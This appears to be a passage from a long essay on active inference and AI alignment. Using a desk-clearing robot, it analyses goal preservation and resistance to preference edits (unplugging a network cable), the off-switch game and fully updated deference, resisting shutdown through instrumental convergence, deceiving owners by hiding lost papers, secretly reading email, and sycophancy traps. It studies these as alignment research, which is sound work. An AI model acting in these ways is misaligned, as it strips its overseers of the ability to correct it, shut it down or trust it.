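An edit to C lasts only if nothing else changes C. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) points out that preferences need not stay fixed. In some designs, the agent revises them from experience. Sajid and colleagues built one such method, called Pepper. The agent starts with an equal count for every outcome or hidden state. After each episode, it adds to the counts of those it encountered, and the totals become its preferences for the next episode, so it comes to prefer whatever it encounters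 often.

In one experiment, agents moved around a three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. They developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and those that started beside one stayed there. In a two-dimensional world, agents learned to prefer the neutral tiles that covered most of the map over the few special ones. Nobody had chosen these goals, and Sajid and colleagues write that without a reward function "we forego control over the agent's behavior". They advise against using Pepper where people need that control, as in autonomous vehicles.

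The same rule could undo the edit to the desk-clearing robot. Suppose the robot stores its edited preferences as counts of 800 pleased owners, 199 neutral and 1 upset. Over the next few months, it observes 700 reactions to the work of a human cleaner in the same office: 560 pleased, 133 neutral and 7 upset. The preference for an upset owner rises from 0.001 to 0.0047. G is then 1.60 for discarding a crumpled stack and 1.63 for leaving it, so the robot goes back to discarding. Observing seven upset owners has made it less averse to upsetting people, because the rule bases preferences on how often outcomes occur, whether or not anyone wanted them.

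The designer can prevent this by freezing C after the edit, but then the agent can't learn anything more about what its owner prefers.

### Agents that foresee the edit

So far the robot has not known that an edit is coming. Now suppose it predicts that the designer will change its preferences tonight unless it unplugs its network cable, which is on the desk. It also predicts that, as a result of the change, it will leave a crumpled stack tomorrow that it would otherwise have discarded.

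The robot has to compare these two futures using its old preferences, because it has no others yet. Under those preferences, leaving the stack scores 1.66 and discarding it scores 1.30. Preventing the edit therefore improves G by 0.36 for each such stack, or about 36 nats for a robot that plans 100 stacks ahead. The robot will unplug the cable unless doing so itself makes G much worse. The edit would score better under the designer's new preferences, but those don't affect the decision until someone installs them.

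The robot's incentive to prevent an edit depends on what the edit changes. With the information term switched off, the old robot would also leave the stack, so it would gain nothing by preventing the edit. The incentive applies to good preferences as much as to bad ones. Once edited, the robot would have a reason, worth 0.61 nats per stack, to stop anyone from restoring the old version.

This is an older argument in a new setting. Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future. They compared three kinds of agent that can all rewrite their own goals.

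| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Does it predict how a change of goals would alter its actions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have at the time | No | Adopts a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | No | Indifferent to changes, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present ones | Yes | Keeps its goals |

Hedonistic, realistic and ignorant agents each have a counterpart in active inference. A hedonistic robot would set its prior preferences, C, equal to whatever it already predicted, which makes risk zero even if it clears no desks. Pepper slowly moves an agent's preferences in that direction, although the agent doesn't plan the change. The robot that unplugs its cable is realistic. An ordinary pymdp agent is ignorant because it scores fixed sequences of actions and assumes that it will carry them out.

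Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent will not make changes that harm its present goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for agents that rewrite themselves. Neither proof covers edits by other people. Everitt and colleagues do say that a realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct a badly specified goal, but they infer this from their theory and don't prove it as a separate theorem. Their agents maximise expected utility, whereas G includes a term for information, but the argument still applies to active inference agents because it requires only that the agent foresee the edit and score the results with its present C. The simulated agents of Sajid and Torresan modelled nothing beyond a grid or a room, so those experiments could not have shown this resistance.

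### Keeping the preferences out of reach

One reply is that the designer can leave C out of the agent's model of the world. The theory gives this some support, because an agent infers what lies outside its Markov blanket, and C lies inside. An agent that does not represent its preferences as something that can change has no reason to defend them. Such an agent is ignorant in Everitt and colleagues' sense and has the weakness they describe. The desk-clearing robot might throw away the laptop that stores its preferences, because nothing in its model connects the laptop with its own future behaviour.

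A capable agent is also hard to keep ignorant of such edits. The robot can learn about them without representing C at all, by noticing that its arms leave more stacks on desks after the designer visits. The designer is part of the robot's surroundings and, in most active inference models, so are its arms. An agent that improves its model by finding regularities in its surroundings will tend to discover this pattern. Da Costa and colleagues also want aligned agents to infer people's plans and mental states, which would include a plan to edit the agent.

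The designer could instead let the agent know about C but prevent it from changing C, for example by storing C on hardware that only the designer can write to. The agent may still be able to influence the person who edits C. Suppose the designer changes the robot's preferences only after an owner complains. A robot that foresees this and plans 100 stacks ahead gains 36 nats by avoiding complaints, the same amount it gained by unplugging the cable. It could avoid them by being more careful with everyone's papers, or by discarding doubtful stacks only when their owners are on holiday.

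## Aligning an agent by having it model other people's preferences

An agent with frozen preferences can't learn what a new owner wants. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa and colleagues propose that the agent instead infer each person's preferences and act on them. The desk-clearing robot would then learn from its owner that a signed contract matters more than a takeaway menu. The proposal treats people as active inference agents too, so a person's model of the world includes their preferences.

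### Well-being as model evidence

Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being at time t as the log evidence for that person's generative model, and harm as its negative:

well-being(t) = ln P(d) = −harm(t)

Here d is the data the person has at that time, and P(d) is the probability that the person's model assigns to it. In practice, an agent would use free energy, which bounds this quantity. An agent is aligned with someone when it has high evidence under that person's model, meaning that it behaves as the model predicts.

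Suppose the owner's model gives a probability of 0.80 to finding that the robot has removed only rubbish, 0.19 to finding the stack untouched, and 0.01 to finding wanted papers gone. The harm in each case is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which gives 0.22, 1.66 and 4.61 nats.

This definition is fairly well established in the active inference literature. Da Costa and colleagues add that equations built on it reproduce how biological collectives behave when harmed. This supports the definition as a description of populations under stress, but it doesn't show that a person is better off whenever their observations are more probable.

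### Do people want what they expect?

The definition works only if a person's expectations are also their preferences. In active inference, this follows from how an agent scores plans. In the version of risk that Da Costa and colleagues use, the agent's predictions when no plan is specified serve as its preferences. A creature that keeps itself warm is warm most of the time, so its model gives warmth a high probability before it has chosen any plan.

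A modeller can also start from a person's utilities and turn them into expectations. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (2014) makes the prior probability of each outcome proportional to the exponential of its value. Taking the logarithm of the probability then recovers the value, up to an additive constant and a scale factor. A robot that had inferred the owner's three probabilities could therefore calculate that the owner prefers a clear desk to an untouched stack by 1.44 nats, and an untouched stack to missing papers by 2.94 nats.

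However, people expect many things they don't want. Suppose the previous cleaner threw away wanted papers so often that the owner now thinks there is a 70% chance of it happening again. A robot that treated this forecast as a preference would count losing the papers as 0.36 nats of harm and keeping them as 1.20, so it would conclude that the owner is better off without them.

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) argues that one prediction cannot serve as a belief and a desire at the same time. A prediction that acts as a desire needs high precision, so that the person changes the world to match it instead of revising it. But raising its precision gives less weight to the evidence against it, and a belief has to respond to evidence. Someone reaching for a mug has to represent both where their hand is and where they want it to be. The paper also cites people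 with drug addictions, who can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel strongly compelled to take it.

Defenders of the framework have replied that some predictions take priority over others in the brain's hierarchy. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) calls these "first priors". *Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) treats the split between belief and desire as unnecessary and describes desire as an inference that runs from the agent's emotional state down to its confidence in particular plans.

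These replies may explain how a prediction can motivate someone, but a robot would still have to find out which of the owner's predictions are motivating. This problem doesn't arise for the robot's own model, because its designer stored its preferences separately, in C. If people have something like C, the robot should measure well-being against that part of their model alone, and inferring the model as a whole is no longer enough to learn what they value.

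### Asimov's First Law as a formula

A thing can have high evidence under someone's model without being helpful. Da Costa and colleagues point out that a rock lying still is aligned with them in this sense. They use Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics to illustrate an agent that actively helps, but do not recommend the laws as a solution.

The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Their version starts from expected free energy and discards every external variable except the harm to one person, the target:

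G = KL[P(FE | a, d) ‖ P(FE | d)] + E[−ln P(o | FE, d)]

FE is the target's harm, a is the agent's course of action, d is the data the agent already has, and o is what it will observe. The two terms are again risk and ambiguity, but both now concern only how the target is doing. The designer chooses a preferred distribution that favours low harm, such as one that decays exponentially as harm increases.

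For the desk-clearing robot, suppose the preferred probability of each level of harm is proportional to e^(−k × harm), where k sets how steeply the probability falls as harm increases. Assume the robot will be able to tell exactly how the owner is doing, so ambiguity is zero. It cannot ask about the stack, and it again thinks the papers are 60% likely to be rubbish.

| Plan | Predicted harm to the owner (nats) | G when k = 1 | G when k = 3 |
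|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 0.22 with probability 0.6; 4.61 with probability 0.4 | 1.30 | 4.60 |
| Leave | 1.66 for certain | 1.66 | 4.33 |

When k is 1, the preferred distribution matches the owner's probabilities, and the robot throws away papers that have a 40% chance of being wanted. It leaves them only if k is above about 2.1. So even if the robot infers the owner's model perfectly, its behavior still depends on how strongly the designer decides it should avoid harm.

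The risk term can also make the robot prefer a small chance of harm to none, because risk is zero only when the predicted harm matches the preferred distribution exactly. With k at 1, a plan that is certain to please the owner has a G of 0.22. A plan that pleases the owner 80% of the time, leaves the stack 19% of the time and destroys wanted papers 1% of the time has a G of zero, so the robot prefers it. With k at 3, the certain plan has the lower G of the two, at 0.01 against 0.42. But a plan that leaves the stack about 1.3% of the time and otherwise pleases the owner then has a G of almost exactly zero, so the robot prefers that plan to the certain one. Scoring plans by expected harm alone would avoid this.

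Because the agent works from the target's model, it looks only as far ahead as it believes the target does, and may not protect people from things they can't foresee. Da Costa and colleagues expect this problem to ease when an agent serves several people, since it would then plan as far ahead as the most far-sighted of them.

### Harm to more than one person

To cover several people, Da Costa and colleagues replace the single target's harm with a list of each person's harm. In the version they sketch, the agent has the same preferred distribution for each person and multiplies these distributions together, so everyone's well-being counts equally and independently. If the targets are all the humans in the environment, the formula becomes a version of the First Law.

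With exponential preferences, multiplying the distributions amounts to adding the harms. Suppose five people share an office and the robot can either clear every desk, which destroys one person's wanted papers, or clear only that person's desk safely and leave the other four untouched. The first plan causes 4.61 + 4 × 0.22, or 5.50 nats of harm, and the second causes 0.22 + 4 × 1.66, or 6.87. So the robot destroys the papers to spare four people an uncleared desk. A designer who thought no number of untidy desks justified this would need a different joint distribution, and active inference does not determine which one to use. Da Costa and colleagues call the choice "a complex ethical and societal question" and leave it outside the scope of their paper.

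Counting everyone's nats equally may not treat people equally either. Someone who has lost papers before and puts the chance of losing them again at 10% experiences 2.30 nats of surprise when it happens, half as much as the owner in the earlier example. A colleague who gives an uncleared desk a probability of 0.01% experiences 9.21 nats on finding one. The formula therefore gives more weight to people with exacting expectations than to those who have learned to expect little. It could also reward an agent for making a person's world simpler and easier to predict.

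### Learning to obey, and learning to deceive

Asimov's Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Da Costa and colleagues argue that an agent with the First Law could learn both. They restore the other external variables to the formula, give the agent flat preferences over them, so that it starts out indifferent, and let it learn preferences from experience. People find disobedience surprising, which counts as harm, so the agent would learn to obey. It might also learn to protect itself, because a robot that no longer exists can't prevent harm.

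They offer no simulation of this. Pepper, the preference-learning method of Sajid and colleagues, would not reliably produce it, because a robot that often encountered disobedience could learn to prefer disobedience. The argument requires a method that favours outcomes because they reduce harm to other people.

Even if the learning worked, the robot would obey only while it believed that obeying reduced harm. Suppose the owner assigns a 5% probability to being disobeyed, which makes disobedience a harm of 3.00 nats, and orders the robot to throw out a stack. If the robot is certain that the stack contains something the owner will miss, it expects obeying to cause 4.61 nats of harm, so it refuses. The owner may want that on reflection, but the robot would refuse just as firmly if it were certain but wrong about the stack. Da Costa and colleagues accept that these agents would do what makes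 people better off even against explicit orders. They suggest limiting the agents' ability to intervene until they understand people well enough.

The agent might also lie. The definition measures harm from the data a person has, so an owner who hasn't discovered that a contract is missing isn't yet harmed by its loss. A robot that had thrown the contract away could keep the owner's well-being high by hiding the loss, provided the owner was unlikely to find out within the robot's planning horizon. Da Costa and colleagues recognise that a benevolent agent may deceive or manipulate people for their own good, which they compare to telling white lies. They also warn that an agent that models people but isn't benevolent can use its model to manipulate them for its own ends.

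They describe all this as conceptual. An agent that can represent others whose generative models differ from its own "remains to be developed", and they think anything beyond toy examples of the Three Laws is a long way off.

### What behaviour reveals about preferences

To act on a person's preferences, the agent has to infer them from what the person does. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that the agent could assume people choose actions that minimise expected free energy, or some other objective, and then infer the model that would produce their behaviour, as computational psychiatrists do with patients. This is easier if the agent can assume that the person's model is the same as its own.

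Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any preferences, even if the observer can predict the person's every action.

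Suppose the owner always takes discarded contracts back out of the bin. The robot could explain this in at least three ways:

- The owner wants the contracts and acts sensibly.
- The owner wants to be rid of them and consistently does the opposite of what would achieve that.
- The owner has no preference and retrieves contracts out of habit.

All three predict the same actions, but a robot that believed the second would shred the contracts as a favour.

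The second explanation is about as simple as the first, although it seems absurdly complicated, so the usual scientific preference for simpler hypotheses doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and reversing both takes only a few extra symbols. They also argue that explanations like the third are simpler than any realistic account of human preferences, because a realistic account has to specify many biases in detail. One of their examples is that irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

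This difficulty applies to the proposal by Da Costa and colleagues, who expect an agent to refine its model of a person by maximising model evidence, that is, by making the model as accurate and as simple as it can. The models of the sensible owner and the perverse one fit the data equally well and are nearly equally complex, so any preference for the sensible one has to come from the agent's prior beliefs about how people plan. Asking the owner does not solve this, because an answer is also behaviour, and a perverse owner would give perverse answers.

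Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption, and they don't think the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. Da Costa and colleagues want to give agents the core knowledge that humans use to understand one another, which might supply some of these assumptions. But Da Costa and colleagues' assumption that people minimise expected free energy is also normative, and if it is wrong about someone's biases, the agent will mistake those biases for preferences.

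### Simulations of agents that model one another

Researchers have begun to build small agents that model each other. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) placed two agents on a three-by-three grid. One agent kept its beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about what the other agent believed, and used both to predict the other's next move before choosing its own.

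In the first task, the agents had to swap opposite corners, and any that met on the same square became stuck permanently. Two ordinary agents took the shortest route and collided in the centre. When one agent could model the other, it expected the centre to be occupied and went around. In the second task, both agents knew of the same apple. Two ordinary agents headed for it, and only one ate. When one agent could model the other, it searched elsewhere and found another apple.

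The modelling agent cooperated because cooperation served its own goals. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tested what happens when the two conflict. Their agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent chose actions by weighing its own expected free energy against its partner's:

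G = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other

The researchers fixed λ, the degree of concern for the partner, and compared agents that could learn about their partner from its moves with agents that could not.

| Pair of identical agents | Learns about its partner | λ | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | No | 0 | 0% |
| Predicting only | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| Empathic | Yes | 0.6 | 95% |

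So learning to predict a partner did not increase cooperation when agents had no concern for the partner's payoff, and increased it modestly when they already had some. With λ at 0.4 for both agents, learning raised mutual cooperation from 28.5% to 53%.

Concern also made agents easy to exploit. Paired with a self-interested agent, the empathic one earned 4.99 points less per round. Against a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway, because it valued the result of cooperating more. Cooperating with a defector gives the agent 0 and the partner 5, which the agent values at 0.6 × 5 = 3, while defecting gives both of them 1, which it values at 1. An agent needs a λ of only 0.2 to cooperate with a partner sure to defect, but 0.4 to cooperate with one sure to cooperate, because the defector gains more from the agent's cooperation.

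Albarracin and colleagues calculated both players' scores directly from the game's payoffs, so their experiment tests what happens once an agent cares about its partner's known preferences, but not whether it can infer them. They expect the same result from any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcomes, whether or not it uses active inference.

As a remedy for exploitation, they suggest making an agent's concern depend on how much concern it infers in its partner, but they have not implemented this. It could protect agents from each other, but an assistant built this way would care less about people it judged to be selfish, and its judgment could be wrong.

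## Asking and deferring when the agent is uncertain

An agent that may be wrong about what someone wants can ask before it acts. Da Costa and colleagues argue that active inference agents will tend to do this without a special rule, because minimising expected free energy (G) makes them both cautious and inquisitive. The risk term steers an agent away from outcomes that have a low probability under its preferences. The ambiguity term makes it seek observations that reveal the state of the world. Da Costa and colleagues expect the ambiguity term to dominate at first in an unfamiliar setting, so an AI assistant would begin by asking clarifying questions about a request. They also liken the agent's caution to proposals for penalising actions that cause large, irreversible changes.

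They ran no simulations of this, but the desk-clearing robot behaves as they predict and asks about a stack that it thinks is 60% likely to be rubbish. It asks because the answer lets it avoid upsetting the owner, not out of curiosity, since it would learn just as much by discarding the stack.

### Experiments that do harm

If the robot can't ask, it discards the stack. It does so only because G includes a 0.67-nat credit for finding out whether the papers were wanted, even though finding out this way destroys them.

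The risk term doesn't prevent this. Ambiguity is zero for both plans, so G equals risk. A guaranteed neutral reaction is further from the robot's preferred distribution than a gamble between a pleased owner and an upset one, so it has the higher risk. The formula also doesn't distinguish irreversible outcomes from reversible ones.

A longer planning horizon would help in this case. If the robot expected the owner back tomorrow and scored only the owner's final reaction, waiting to ask would have a G of 0.13, and the robot would leave the papers alone until then. But only a destructive test can settle some questions, and the credit for information can be much larger than 0.67 nats. Learning which of 1,000 equally likely possibilities is true gives a credit of 6.91 nats. The robot prefers a neutral owner to an upset one by only 2.94 nats, so if it had no preference about what it might find,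 it would run the test even if that were certain to upset the owner.

A designer could switch off the information term, and the robot would still ask when it could. But the robot would look for information only when it could foresee using it within its planning horizon.

### The off-switch game

An agent that values information only for its use can still have a good reason to defer to people. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human, who knows U, and it has three options:

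- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action only if U is not negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the benefit of the action when it is good and spares it the harm when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Its advantage over the next best option is

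Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }

The first quantity is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting at once.

The desk-clearing robot's preferences fit the off-switch game if we measure them against a neutral owner. Discarding rubbish is then worth +1.44 and discarding wanted papers −2.94. If the robot is 60% confident that the papers are rubbish, the expected gain from discarding them is 0.86 and the expected loss is 1.18, so waiting is worth 0.86 more than leaving the papers alone, the next best option. Under both theories, the robot should consult the owner. If it can't, it leaves the papers alone in the off-switch game but throws them away under active inference.

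The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as evidence about U. If it treats being switched off as a random event, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. An active inference agent would likewise need a model in which being switched off is evidence that its plan was bad.

### When the human makes mistakes or knows less

People also press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. They model an imperfect human as one who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when a robot defers to such a person. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ,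 it defers only when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Suppose β is 1 and the robot expects the action to be worth 1. With a standard deviation of 2, the limit is 2, which is above the expected value, so the robot waits for permission. If further learning halves the standard deviation, the limit falls to 0.5 and the robot acts without asking. The paper also found that robots that would each defer alone may stop deferring when they act together, unless the total value of their actions is the sum of the individual values.

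Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code to delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, the assistant knows which version the code was written for, and neither can tell the other.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
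|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and forbid it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant waits only with the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since the older code can at worst fail harmlessly. Garber and colleagues show that in some games, giving the human more information makes the best assistant defer less.

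The game also lasts only one round. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. If it proposes the −1 action and the human tells it to shut down, it does better by staying on and proposing the +1 action in the next round. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", solves this, because an order to shut down then means neither action is worth taking.

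### When the agent has learned enough

As the desk-clearing robot becomes more confident that a stack is rubbish, it has less to gain from asking. The difference in G between discarding and asking is 2.94 nats multiplied by the probability that the papers are wanted.

| Belief in "rubbish" | G for asking | G for discarding | Advantage of asking | Chance of discarding without asking, at pymdp's default precision |
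|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 | 1.30 | 1.18 | Below 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 38% |
| 99.9% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.003 | 49% |

In these figures, asking adds nothing to G. If interrupting the owner adds 0.05 to G, the robot stops asking once it is more than 98.3% confident. Making the robot more averse to upsetting people hardly changes this threshold, because G depends on the logarithm of the preference. Cutting the preference for an upset owner from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the threshold only to 99.1%.

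Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made a general objection of this kind, known as the problem of fully updated deference. He argues that an agent that defers because people know something it doesn't has a better option than letting them switch it off. It can stay on, learn what they know, and then act on its own conclusions. If it foresees that it will one day know enough, it has a reason to resist being switched off now. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection alongside replies from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game.

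Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised part of this problem. In their game the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision, and they warn that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. An agent that minimises expected free energy also doesn't favour asking over other ways of finding out. If the desk-clearing robot could read the owner's email to learn which papers were wanted, and expected the owner not to notice, that plan would have the same G as asking, 0.13.

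Russell replies that an agent should start with a broad range of hypotheses about what people want and narrow them gradually. While it could still learn more, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. In his view, it could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. If the goal it settled on differed from people's real preferences by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

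Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that under any learning rule people currently know how to write down, the agent's conclusions at that point would be far from real human values. *Astral Codex Ten* identifies the central question as whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that evidence can't correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's result on inferring preferences suggests that it could, even with a broad prior, because some false hypotheses about a person predict the same behaviour as the true one.

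Freedman and Gleave question whether people would want constant deference. An assistant that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless, and they think one that asked only when it had doubts might be better, provided its confidence matched how often it was right. If the desk-clearing robot's confidence is accurate, it stops asking when the owner wants fewer than 2 stacks in 100, which many owners would accept. In their examples, agents that disobey a shutdown order usually pause or gather more information, and are unlikely to go ahead with the plan the human rejected.

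### Confident and wrong

Deference matters most when the agent's confidence is misplaced. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies robots that are uncertain about human preferences but have a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in their reward function. One action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability. A faulty robot values the −50 at +54, so it takes the action whatever it learns and ignores an order to shut down. This happens in 5% of games, and the loss is large enough to make the average outcome negative however the human plays.

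The desk-clearing robot could fail in a similar way. If a mistake in its likelihood array A swapped the meanings of "keep it" and "throw it away", the robot would ask about every stack, believe it had understood the answers, discard all the wanted papers and leave the rubbish.

An agent can also become confidently wrong without a programming error. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can reason correctly from everything it observes and still settle into harmful behaviour if none of the models it can represent matches reality. The paper uses the Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics. The agent's actions determine what data it sees, and it adopts whichever of its available models fits those data best. If the same actions are best under that model, the agent is in equilibrium and has no reason to change. For example, a chatbot whose model doesn't distinguish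 approval from accuracy will agree with a mistaken user, receive approval and take it as evidence that agreeing was right.

The desk-clearing robot can fall into such a trap. Suppose it starts work when nobody is available to answer questions, so it discards 100 crumpled stacks, 40 of which were wanted. The owners of 39 of these never notice the loss or never connect it with the robot, and the robot treats silence as proof that the papers were rubbish. After one complaint about 100 stacks, it concludes that crumpled stacks are 99% likely to be rubbish. When people return, it could ask them, but the penalty for asking is 0.05 and it values an answer at only 0.03, so it doesn't. It therefore never hears the answers that would correct it, and every new stack confirms its belief.

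Xu and colleagues derive conditions under which sycophancy becomes stable or alternates with honest behaviour, depending on the rewards. Deception can persist however severe the penalties are, if the agent's model leads it to underestimate them. They tested these predictions on six language models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and report that safe behaviour occurred only within narrow ranges of rewards. The results support the theory as a description of how the models behave, but don't show that the models have the kind of beliefs it assumes.

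Xu and colleagues propose a remedy called "Subjective Model Engineering": designing the agent's possible beliefs so that none of them can justify unsafe behaviour. Active inference suits this approach better than most methods because its model is explicit. A designer could add a hidden state for "wanted, but the owner hasn't noticed", so that the robot no longer treats the owner's silence as proof. But the designer has to know that the state is missing, and the robot's own data would not reveal this.

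### Deference as a separate rule

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little of the system as possible. He recommends a small module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that overrides everything else when it receives a shutdown command. In his game, a robot with such an override gives the human an average payoff of 0.9. The override alone is not enough, because a faulty robot that can avoid situations where the command would reach it does so, and the losses return.

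*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further by making deference a goal in its own right. The agent has five objectives: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, its task. They are weighted so that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference, however confident the agent is. The paper proves that such an agent defers in the one-round game even when the human and the agent have different information. For longer games, it proves an upper bound on the probability of a violation when the agent has learned each objective imperfectly.

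A designer could add a similar rule to the desk-clearing robot by removing every plan that discards papers without asking. The robot would then ask even at 99% confidence, but because of the rule and not because it minimises expected free energy.

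## Self-evidencing and the drive to persist

A shutdown rule is easier to keep in place if the agent has no reason of its own to stay on. Active inference describes agents as gathering evidence for a model of their own continued existence, which can seem to give them such a reason. However, this description implies a drive to persist only if it is taken as advice about how to build agents, rather than as a claim about how things behave.

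### A description and a design

The descriptive reading is the free-energy principle's claim that anything that persists can be described as if it gathered evidence for a model of itself. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston explains that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence, and that self-evidencing is one interpretation of it. He compares this to an astronomer who treats the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity. That describes the moon's path exactly without implying that the moon is trying to be a sphere, although anyone landing there would need to know about the craters.

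The description is broad enough to cover rocks, which do nothing to keep their surroundings cool. In their 2022 white paper, Friston and colleagues say that the inside of a rock "knows" its surroundings are well below the melting point of rock.

On the design reading, an engineer should give an agent preferences for its own continued operation. The white paper moves from the first reading to this one. It begins by claiming that "everything that exists can be described as engaging in inference". When it later compares active inference with reinforcement learning, it says that an intelligent system "ought to" produce observations consistent with its preferred exchanges with the world, "and thus with its own continued existence".

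The second claim doesn't follow from the first. The designer of an artificial agent decides which observations its model makes probable, and they don't have to be the observations of a running agent. Suppose the desk-clearing robot's prior preferences, C, assign a probability of 0.99 to being off after six in the evening. The robot then gathers evidence for its model by switching itself off. The robot's model in the earlier examples had no "off" outcome, so being switched off could not affect any plan's score. An observer could still describe the robot as a thing that persists while it lasted.

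Selection can connect the two readings. If developers keep and copy whichever agents happen to stay running, later agents will tend to have the preferences that kept the earlier ones running. Animals acquired their drive to survive in a similar way. The drive then comes from selection, and it could arise in agents of any design.

An agent can also protect its own existence without having any preference about existing. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, discusses agents that keep certain variables near target values, as a body does with its temperature. Such an agent could come to avoid its own destruction if those variables would drift far from their targets before it was destroyed. For example, a robot that prefers to keep its motors cool will stay out of a fire. But a clean shutdown doesn't overheat the motors, so this preference gives the robot no reason to resist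 being switched off.

### Instrumental convergence

An agent can have a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping their goals unchanged, because these help with almost any aim. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) apply this to shutdown in *Corrigibility*, arguing that an agent can achieve more of almost any goal by continuing to run.

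The desk-clearing robot shows how large the incentive to stay on can be. Asking its owner about a doubtful stack has a G of 0.13 nats, while being off leaves the stack on the desk, which has a G of 1.66 nats. A robot that plans 100 stacks ahead and understands what the switch does therefore expects to lose about 154 nats by being switched off. It loses nothing if an identical robot will take over, because the owner will be just as pleased. A robot that preferred its own continued operation would still object to being replaced.

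A goal of protecting other people has the same effect, which is how Da Costa and colleagues arrive at Asimov's Third Law. They let the robot protect itself only if this causes no harm, but that condition may not be enough to make it accept shutdown. Suppose ignoring an order to switch off causes the owner 3.00 nats of harm, the figure used earlier for disobedience. Each time the robot then asks about a doubtful stack, it spares the owner an expected 0.86 nats. After four stacks, the expected harm it has prevented is greater than the harm it caused by disobeying.

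Roman Leventov argued in 2022 that active inference formalises instrumental convergence. The theory doesn't fix the period over which an agent minimises expected free energy (G). Leventov thinks the natural choice is the agent's whole lifetime, which for an AI could be indefinite. Total G over an endless future is infinite, so the agent can't compare plans by their totals. But it can keep improving its ability to plan accurately further ahead, whatever its preferences are. He concludes that minimising G and instrumental convergence are the same thing.

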